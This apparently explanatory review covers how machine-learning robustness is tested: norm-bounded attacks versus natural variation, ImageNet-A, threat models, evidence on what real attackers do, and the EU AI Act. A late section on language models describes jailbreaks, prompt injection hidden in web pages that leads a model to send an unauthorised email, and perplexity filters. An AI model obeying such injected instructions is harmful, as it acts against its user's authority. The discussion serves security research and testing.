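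The argument does not extend to fog. Fog that moves every colour value 30% of the way to white changes a CIFAR-10 picture of average brightness by at least 8.3 in L2. That change is not much larger than the noise, but noise has a random direction, so it moves the picture only slightly towards any particular boundary. Fog always moves the picture in the same direction, and that direction may lead straight to an error.

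Robustness does not even transfer reliably from one artificial change to another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack and tested them against 32 attacks of different types and strengths. Three types limited the size of the change by its L1, L2 or L∞ norm. A fourth changed the values that JPEG compression stores, and the fifth, elastic, shifted pixels smoothly to distort the image. Training against strong elastic attacks made models more robust to elastic attacks but less robust to the other four types.

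L2 training gave slightly less protection than L∞ training against L∞ attacks, but more against everything else. The researchers also warn that a tester can make robustness appear to transfer by choosing a mild range of limits for one attack and a harsh range for another.

### Vision-language models

The models in these two studies predate most of today's vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, a widely used example from OpenAI, classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". Some researchers have fine-tuned CLIP on PGD-style attacks to make it more robust.

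*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models, including six of these fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models averaged 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them and 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs. Standard CLIP did better on both. SigLIP 2, which differs from CLIP in its training data and loss function, had the best results overall.

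The result points the same way as the 2020 findings, but the evidence is weaker. Jia and colleagues compare average accuracies for families of models and do not calculate effective robustness. They describe the fine-tuned models' ordinary ImageNet accuracy as comparable to standard CLIP's, but also write that such models often lose accuracy on standard benchmarks. A general loss of accuracy may therefore explain part of the gap. One of their three types of "natural" test is also doubtful, because it consists of animal pictures made by an image generator from prompts evolved to cause errors, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

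Training data still seems to matter a lot. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP-style models with the same architecture but different training sets. On moderately corrupted ImageNet images, the share of successful attacks ranged from 13.2% to 25.8%. Careful selection of the data mattered more than its volume.

Current models remain sensitive to ordinary edits. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models on pictures altered by nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression, brightness changes and fog. These models turn each picture into a list of numbers, an embedding, which other programs then use. The edits often changed the embedding a lot, and glass blur lowered one classifier's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. The spread of a picture's embeddings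 across different strengths of an edit predicted accuracy on the edited versions well. Liu and colleagues did not test whether robustness in a norm ball would have predicted this accuracy equally well, but their measure has the advantage of using the same edits on which it is meant to predict accuracy.

### The nearest error and the probability of error

A norm-bounded search looks for any error within a certain distance of an input, while someone who runs a system in ordinary conditions needs to know how often errors will occur. A system can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, even if the search works perfectly.

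Suppose two models classify the weather from a thermometer reading, and both are right when the reading is exact. Model A errs only if the reading is between 0.50 and 0.51 degrees too high. Model B errs whenever the reading is off by more than 1 degree in either direction. The thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

| | Nearest error | Probability of error, σ = 1 degree | Probability of error, σ = 0.2 degrees |
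|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 degrees | 0.35% | 0.08% |
| Model B | 1.00 degree | 31.7% | less than 0.0001% |

With a distance limit of 0.8 degrees, Model A fails the test and Model B passes. This ranking is right if the thermometer is good, since readings almost never reach the values that Model B gets wrong. With a poor thermometer, though, Model B errs about 90 times as often as Model A, so the ranking is badly wrong. How well the distance to the nearest error predicts performance can therefore depend on how much the readings vary.

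Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, make the same point about individual predictions. They propose measuring the probability that a realistic disturbance u changes the model's answer:

$$P = \int \mathbf{1}[f(x+u) \neq f(x)]\; p_x(u)\, du$$

The indicator is 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise, and p_x is the distribution of disturbances expected for that input. p_x can vary between inputs because, for example, a temperature sensor may be less accurate in hot weather than in cold. To estimate P, the tester draws many disturbances from p_x, runs the model on each altered input and calculates the fraction of answers that change.

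Two inputs at the same distance from a boundary can have quite different probabilities of being misclassified when disturbed. If the boundary curves around an input, disturbances in many directions cross it, but if it curves away, disturbances in only a few directions do. Even when the boundary is flat, the direction of the disturbances matters. A sensor whose errors run mostly parallel to the boundary will seldom cause a wrong answer.

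Scher and Trügler tested two small classifiers, one for iris flowers and one for radar signals from the upper atmosphere, with 10,000 simulated disturbances per input. They ranked the inputs by distance to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changed, and again by the probability that a disturbance would change the answer. The two rankings partly differed, and how closely the measures agreed depended on the size of the disturbances, as in the thermometer example.

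They expect sampling to fail for inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs, because no sample can cover the whole region around an input. That makes it hard to find the nearest error, but it doesn't prevent us from estimating a probability. With 10,000 random disturbances and a true probability of 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points in any number of dimensions. Randomised smoothing relies on this when it estimates vote shares for photographs. The harder problem with photographs is writing down p_x. Gaussian noise is easy to sample, but nobody has a formula for all the ways a street's appearance may change by tomorrow.

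For classifiers built from decision trees, the calculation can be exact. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (Schweimer and Scher, 2022) uses the trees' thresholds to divide the input space into boxes, each with a single label, and then adds up the probability that a disturbed input falls into a box with the original label. The number of boxes grows very quickly, and ten features with nine thresholds each already make 10^10 boxes. The exact method also needs disturbances that follow a normal distribution or can be converted to one.

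Both measures count changed answers, not errors, so they also count changes of answer that are correct.

### Learning how pictures vary

Realistic variation in photographs can be learned from examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls the result a model of natural variation, a network G that takes a picture x and a setting δ and returns the same scene under different conditions, for example with more snow. Adversarial training can then search over these settings instead of pixel changes, with G(x, δ) replacing x + δ in the usual objective. The limit now applies to the conditions that G may produce, such as the amount of snow, so individual pixels can change a lot.

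Another part of Robey's thesis relaxes the demand that a model withstand every change. Training normally minimizes the highest loss in the ball. Robey's alternative, probabilistic robustness, ignores the small share of changes that cause the highest losses and minimizes the highest loss among the rest. If a tester ignored the worst 1% of readings from the poor thermometer, Model A would pass and Model B would fail.

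A realistic test requires both ideas. Ignoring the worst 1% of random points in a norm ball would discard most adversarial changes, but the remaining 99% would still be noise patterns that no camera produces. A learned model of variation produces more plausible pictures but can only reproduce the kinds of variation in its training data. It may also have the faults of other image generators, including changing an image's correct label. Robey tests whether a model of variation learned on one dataset can be reused on others, which matters because testers rarely have pictures of every place and condition.

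### Rewording a programming task

Rewording is a natural source of variation in language model inputs, because users phrase the same request in many ways. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measured how much a programming task can be reworded before a model writes a different program. "Operational" means the variation arises in ordinary use, without an attacker, and "micro" means the test uses small changes to single inputs.

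The test used 900 descriptions of Java programming tasks. An algorithm paraphrased each description by replacing words with others that have similar word vectors, then sorted the paraphrases by distance from the original. The model received them in order, closest first, until the program written for a paraphrase behaved differently from the one written for the original description. On average this happened after two to three words had changed, and sooner for more complex tasks.

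Despite its name, the test is close to a distance-bounded search. It records the distance to the first failure but does not estimate how often a user's wording would cause one. Its result also depends on how distance is measured. When the researchers sorted paraphrases by the number of changed words, the first failure came after only 1.1 to 1.4 replacements. That measure could not separate any of the four models, whereas measuring similarity in meaning separated most of them.

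Some paraphrases are also unlike anything a programmer would write, such as "Publish a Java program to replace one specified portrayed made another character". Paul and colleagues allow such text because users make mistakes, but people seldom write "portrayed" when they mean "character". A model that responds with a different program may do so because the request is unclear.

The procedure runs the model only once on each paraphrase, so random variation between runs can also be counted as sensitivity to wording. The four models (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon) are several generations old, so the average of two to three words does not describe current systems.

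### Choosing hard inputs instead of making them

A tester can also leave inputs unaltered and collect the ones that models get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. The pictures in ImageNet-A fit the definition of an adversarial example because the researchers chose them to cause errors, but each one is a real photograph. An attacker could do the same, submitting ordinary inputs until one succeeds.

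The researchers downloaded labelled photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, such as Persian cat for lynx, and picked clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the first filter, 1,452 passed the second and 80 reached the final set.

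The 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A were also very hard for other networks. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly, though ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on standard pictures of the same classes. People scored about 90% on ImageNet-A. Because the photographs are unmodified, the usual objections about strange noise patterns or copied labels do not apply to these failures.

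Hendrycks and colleagues also report that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. This fits the other evidence but adds little to it, because the networks' accuracy was already very low.

Selecting inputs that one model gets wrong can also make a second model look better when the two are wrong equally often but on different inputs. If two models are each wrong on 10% of photographs and share half of their errors, then on a test set made up only of the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 50%, although they are equally accurate on the full set of photographs.

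Taori and colleagues found signs of this in ImageNet-A. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that point, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On test sets collected without such a filter, accuracy dropped less at first and then improved much more slowly. Scores also rose quickly on SWAG, a filtered set of questions about everyday situations. The best model at its publication scored 59%, and two months later BERT scored 86%, slightly above a human expert. A filtered test can therefore seem extremely hard mainly because it was built from the weaknesses of one generation of models.

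### Easy questions, repeated and varied

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied the same idea to current general-purpose models. Their test has 544 short questions that should be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. The writers kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a variant only if one of seven models did. At least three out of four people also had to answer the seed correctly.

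The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, without making the task harder. Each has its own reference answer, so the testers do not have to assume that a small change preserves the label.

Kelly and colleagues ran 18 newer models six times on each question. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The strictest score for a family is the probability that four tries at each of its four questions, sixteen in all, are all correct. If a model gets question j right in c_j of its six tries, the estimate is

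$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where each of the four factors has its own denominator of 15. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 tries reduces the score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. By this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If errors had fallen at random across tries, the average would have been only about 60%, so the errors were concentrated in particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong tries.

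These results support part of the reasoning behind distance-bounded testing. Strong models can fail on a close variant of a question they answer reliably, and a test with one version of each question will miss many of these failures. But the changes that exposed the failures were ones a person might make, such as rearranging objects, and none required a norm or a search tailored to the model under test.

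The questions are still not a sample of ordinary use. People wrote them for the test, and an image generator made most of the pictures. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also makes the questions harder for models than everyday questions of the same kind. When they reduced each family from five questions to four, they usually dropped either a variant with a suspected flaw or the one models found easiest.

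The writers chose which questions to keep based on the errors of seven models, none of which were among the 18 tested. This avoids the worst distortion in ImageNet-A. But answers from tested models influenced the later quality checks and the choice of which variant to drop, so the selection was not fully independent of them. Also, three of the seven models came from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same company, the filter will have kept more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models, which may partly explain OpenAI's lead in the ranking.

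Selection also affects the human results. Individual people answered 80.3% of the 315 candidate seeds correctly and 90.8% of the 136 that were kept. Accuracy rose partly because the selection rule removed every seed that fewer than three of the four people had solved. People answered each seed only once and never saw the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 85.8%.

To turn a score on selected questions into an error rate for ordinary use, a tester would need to know how common such questions are in ordinary use. The writers discarded every question that all the filtering models answered correctly, but everyday requests include many questions that easy. A model that is wrong on 3% of tries in this test may therefore be wrong much less often on the easy questions its users ask.

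## Robustness as a security problem: threat models and real attacks

An error that ordinary users almost never trigger can still matter if an attacker is looking for it. This is the usual answer to the complaint that norm-bounded tests use inputs that do not occur naturally, since an attacker can send any input that fools the model, however odd it looks. Serban, Poll and Visser's *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives two reasons for studying such inputs: attackers might exploit them, and the inputs suggest that neural networks are not robust. The first reason depends on what attackers want, know and can do, which a threat model specifies.

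### What attackers are free to send

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five levels by the inputs they may send, and looked for a realistic case of each.

| Level | What the attacker may send | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
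| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Most research on defences used rules closest to the first level. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by up to ε under a p-norm. As of July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. A subtle change can delay discovery, but an attacker who fails with one can try an obvious change or start from a different input. For example, people who pirate boxing matches crop the video heavily or record a television screen, and viewers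 put up with both.

The most common example in these papers was a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash has no reason to keep the alterations small. They could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary stop signs more often.

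A spammer often has no seed either, because any message that delivers the advertisement will do. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter whose designers had noticed real spammers misspelling the words that filters look for. They also accept one spam study that limited the number of changes, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit. Small edits can therefore be a reasonable model of an attack if there is evidence that attackers make them.

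Serban and colleagues argue that small and large changes are equally important for security because a model cannot distinguish between them. This is true if only the model examines the input. But a guard at an entrance may notice an obvious disguise that fools the camera.

The background attack that reduced Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model to 0% accuracy tested the content-preserving level. Gilmer and colleagues used it to represent someone uploading an abusive picture of a particular person, who must remain recognisable while everything else can change. They also drew a line at a random angle across each digit. This attack used no knowledge of the model's weights, design or training data, yet it needed a median of only six attempts to cause an error. MNIST's plain backgrounds may make such attacks unusually easy, so the result may not carry over to photographs. It does show that a model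 that withstands skilled attacks within one norm ball can still fail when an unskilled attacker goes outside it.

Removing the distance limit makes the test more realistic but brings back the problem of labelling. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A defence could decline to answer, but it would lose if it confidently gave the wrong answer even once. Because there was no seed image with a known label, a panel of people had to agree unanimously on what each picture showed. The organisers planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team because people had to check them all.

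### An attack that changes nothing

The simplest attack in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues is the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits an ordinary, unaltered input and hopes the model gets it wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, did something similar for fun when they fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

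Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed is vulnerable to this attack, because each makes some errors on its ordinary test set. Many are more vulnerable than an undefended model because they make more such errors. On current leaderboards, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 misclassifies 6.40% of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.50%. An attacker submitting random test pictures would need about 16 attempts on average to fool the robust model and about 200 to fool the ordinary one. The two models differ in more than their resistance to PGD, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

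The ranking reverses against an attacker who uses AutoAttack within the limit. The robust model fails on about a quarter of the pictures, while an ordinary model typically fails on almost all. Robust accuracy alone therefore cannot show which model is more secure, because that depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that people should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it increases errors on ordinary data.

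### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this reasoning and explained why in a section of the same paper. In ordinary machine learning, the error rate on a test set is the main concern, but errors are more useful to an attacker if they are easy to find, happen every time, and are shared by many models. Shared errors let the attacker prepare an input on one model and use it against another.

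The gradient sign method illustrates Goodfellow's argument. For each seed and ε, it gives a single point in the norm ball, and most undefended models make an error there. A random search has essentially no chance of hitting that point, but anyone with the gradient can calculate it. Earlier work by Gilmer and others on an artificial dataset also supports the argument, because a search could reliably find errors even when the model was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

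Goodfellow recommends choosing between models by estimating the conditions in which they will work, including how often an attacker will be present. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker, the expected accuracy is

$$A(q) = (1-q)\,A_{\text{unaltered}} + q\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

The robust CIFAR-10 model scores 93.60% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack. If the ordinary model scores 99.50% and 0%, and q is the share of inputs that are attacks, the two are equally accurate when 5.90(1 − q) = 75.28q, which gives q = 7.3%. Below that share, the ordinary model is the better choice. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for three older models. One defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice, even though it was more robust than the undefended model.

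This calculation gives all errors equal weight, which is seldom realistic. A bank may care far more about one fraudulent login than about many rejected customers, in which case the robust model would be worthwhile at a much smaller q. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the norm ball. If they all knock over the sign instead, the relevant q is zero, however many attackers there are. Goodfellow's argument shows that rare errors can matter for security, but finding out whether attackers look for them requires evidence about real attacks.

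### What real attackers do

The best-known attempt to answer that question is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from universities and companies including Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then studied a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Such detectors check whether a page looks like that of a well-known brand (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*).

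In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages, which experts then had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe these as blurring, cropping and misspelling, and note that none of the pages used an attack from the research literature.

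A deployed model is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and is not immediate, so an attacker gets little of the quick, precise feedback that a search like Square Attack needs.

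The effort and money an attack requires also matter. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so query counts don't reflect how much time people spend. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in money. None of them measured human effort. If software took over more of that effort, sophisticated attacks could become worthwhile for people who now use simple ones.

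Eykholt and colleagues review four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems:

- Security researchers found that Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, had left source code and passwords on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to obtain information about the model.
- Other researchers noticed that the email security company Proofpoint was attaching its model's scores to messages. They trained a copy of the model from these scores and used it to design messages that evaded the original.
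- Researchers at Kaspersky, an antivirus company, tested their own malware detector in a similar way and managed to evade it.
- Two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike images of other people's faces, and fed them to a face-recognition system through a modified phone. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

Only the last case was a crime. The fraudsters' images had to pass for real people but didn't have to stay close to any seed, and Eykholt and colleagues describe the attack as closer to brute force. The Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases show that techniques from research can work against commercial products, but they don't show that criminals use those techniques.

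Later evidence supports this. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues examined ten months of phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies before the recipients reported them. They had to build a tool to overcome cloaking, in which a site hides its malicious content from security scanners. Cloaking can defeat a detector without changing what the victim sees, because the detector never sees the real page. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites a finding by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Attackers usually cannot see the detector's gradients or query it freely, and the features it measures constrain one another.

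### Missing attacks

These records have large gaps. Incident databases omit attacks that nobody notices, and companies may not disclose the ones they do notice. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, was the first to estimate how many incidents the media had not covered. It concluded that incidents specific to machine learning were less common than other security incidents but might still be worth monitoring. An interview study, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), found evidence of partly automated fraud against deployed systems.

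The phishing studies could also have missed sophisticated attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that the detector was unsure about, so their sample excluded any page it had confidently passed. A gradient-based attack often pushes a model to a confident wrong answer. Boulila and colleagues could study only the messages that recipients recognised as phishing. Both studies examined the finished pages or messages, which may not reveal how the attacker made them.

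Apruzzese and colleagues state in their title that real attackers do not compute gradients, but they end their presentation of the work by asking whether attackers do, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." There is good evidence that simple tricks are common and often work, but it is weaker evidence that gradient-based attacks never happen. It comes mostly from phishing, spam and intrusion detection, where attackers seldom have access to the model. They have more access when a system is built on a model with public weights.

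### Different tests for security and reliability

A security tester may need unnatural inputs because an attacker can send them. Whether an input resembles ordinary data matters only if a person or another part of the system would reject it for looking odd. An attacker may need only one error if they can repeat it. The tester still needs a reason to think that an attacker can and would make the changes being tested, and the fact that an altered image is within 8/255 of a random test image is seldom such a reason.

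A reliability tester needs inputs that will occur and some idea of how often. The distance to the nearest error is a poor substitute for this information, as Taori and colleagues' results on natural photographs suggest. The same input can be useful for both reliability and security testing. For example, a misspelled word in an email may come from a hurried customer or from a spammer. The reliability tester has to ask how often customers make that mistake, while the security tester only has to ask whether a spammer could exploit it.

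People who accept that norm-bounded robustness is necessary but not sufficient might still hope that it transfers to real attacks. Training on unrealistic examples would then be enough, and these are much easier to make than realistic ones.

### Training on unrealistic examples

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested in three fields whether training on unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks. In each field, they trained one model on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, and another on realistic ones, then attacked both with a realistic method.

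- For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words ("pKorly executed comedy"). The realistic one was TextFooler.
- Botnets are networks of hijacked computers, and the detector looked for them in records of network traffic. PGD supplied the unrealistic examples by changing the recorded numbers freely. The realistic attack, FENCE, kept related numbers consistent, such as the count of packets and the total number of bytes.
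- For malware, PGD again changed the numbers that describe a program. The realistic attack, AIMED, changed the program file itself and checked that it still ran.

The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | No special training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
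| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Rbot) | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Virut) | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnet detection, even though none of PGD's examples could have come from real traffic. Both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so learning to resist one also helped against the other. The perfect scores call for some caution because FENCE relies on gradients, and gradient masking could produce the same result. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with, with an area under the ROC curve of 63.52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

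For text, training on misspellings improved robustness to TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, by 12–31% as much as training on TextFooler itself did. Against PWWS, another word-replacement attack, the figure was 36–56%. Training four times as long on misspellings did not close the gap.

Dyrmishi and colleagues classed the misspellings as unrealistic partly because a proofreading program caught 87.4% of those that had fooled the model, compared with 7.31% of TextFooler's texts. This is a reasonable test of whether a spellchecker would stop the attack, but a weaker test of realism, because real spammers misspell words and readers in Dyrmishi's later survey found most of TextFooler's texts suspicious. The text results therefore mainly show that training on one type of edit gives limited protection against another.

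For malware, PGD's examples were almost useless. A third method, MoEvA2, produced examples that satisfied every rule the researchers had written for valid programs, such as consistent counts of imported functions, but training on them lowered accuracy slightly, to 75.75%. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Satisfying these rules was not enough because AIMED changed different features from MoEvA2, and changed them much more. PGD was also at a disadvantage because it needs a gradient and the malware detector, a random forest, has none. The researchers had to compute PGD's examples on a separate neural network instead.

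AIMED took about 45 seconds per example and PGD took 0.002 seconds, so a defender can save a lot of time when quickly generated examples work. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that these examples work when they change the same features as a realistic attack, in a similar direction and by a similar relative amount. A defender needs at least some realistic examples to check this.

### Language models

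A distance limit makes sense for a classifier because the correct answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, since the model should then change its answer. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that research on attacks against language models is not making progress, points out that this reason does not apply when the goal is to prevent harmful output. A chat model should not give instructions for building explosives however someone phrases the request. There is no seed whose label must stay the same, so a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, counts as a failure whatever its distance from any other prompt.

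Similarity to an original input is also irrelevant in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. The harm is that the model takes an action its user did not authorise, such as sending an email.

The argument applies only to harmful output. If someone asks a model which of two numbers is larger, the correct answer still depends on the question, so small variations remain a useful test, as in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Context also matters somewhat for harm. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to repeat harmful text included in the prompt. If the model complies, this reveals no meaningful weakness because the attacker already had the text.

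Without a distance limit, success is harder to define and attacks are harder to search for. Testers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and that model can be wrong or be fooled itself. Gradients are also less useful for attacking text than for attacking images. The strongest attacks on image classifiers came from optimisation, but Rando and colleagues report that for language models, automated optimisation typically produces gibberish and people still find stronger attacks by hand. The evidence they cite for the second claim is from 2024.

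Defenders can detect gibberish because it is unnatural. A perplexity check blocks any prompt that is far less predictable to a language model than usual. This makes naturalness part of the threat model, because the attacker now has to write fluent text. But the check can miss harmful prompts that are fluent, as many handwritten ones are. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that a single typo can sharply raise the perplexity of a short sentence, so the check may block honest users.

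Rando and colleagues see value in norm-bounded research because it has clear rules and researchers could measure progress on it, though the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Researchers could set similar rules for language models, for example by limiting how much of a sentence an attacker may change. Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they aim to find real security weaknesses or to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge them by that aim. For scientific understanding, it does not matter that no real attacker follows the rules.

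### Robustness under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems, including some used in healthcare, education and law enforcement. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For reliability, systems should be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The cybersecurity provisions cover attacks and list adversarial examples among the threats that providers should address where appropriate. The article does not set metrics or thresholds.

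*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a provider has to specify which aspect of performance should remain stable and what changes it should withstand. It compares two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One, a security test, subjected a kidney cancer classifier to six attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, at three strengths each. The other, a reliability test, trained a network to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured how much the network's ability to separate healthy from diseased cases declined.

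Tamponi and colleagues explain the difference by the conditions each system is likely to face. They consider deliberate manipulation plausible in digital pathology, and they expect the X-ray system to be used on new populations. But a kidney-cancer classifier will also be used on images from new hospitals and scanners, and withstanding AutoAttack would not show that it can handle them, so a provider may well need both tests.

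Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a provider that follows the official ones is legally presumed to comply. In 2025, the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted defined it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which does not distinguish faults, such as a broken scanner, from attacks. A planned addition was to cover both adversarial robustness and distribution shift, but only for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that it would be specific enough and proposed a standard for each field, listing the changes that matter in that field.

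The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which makes the two kinds of test hard to combine. Testing on another hospital's X-rays gives a rough estimate of how often the system will be wrong there. A search within a norm ball shows that errors exist, but not how likely anyone is to exploit them, so the provider has to estimate that likelihood separately, using evidence about attackers.
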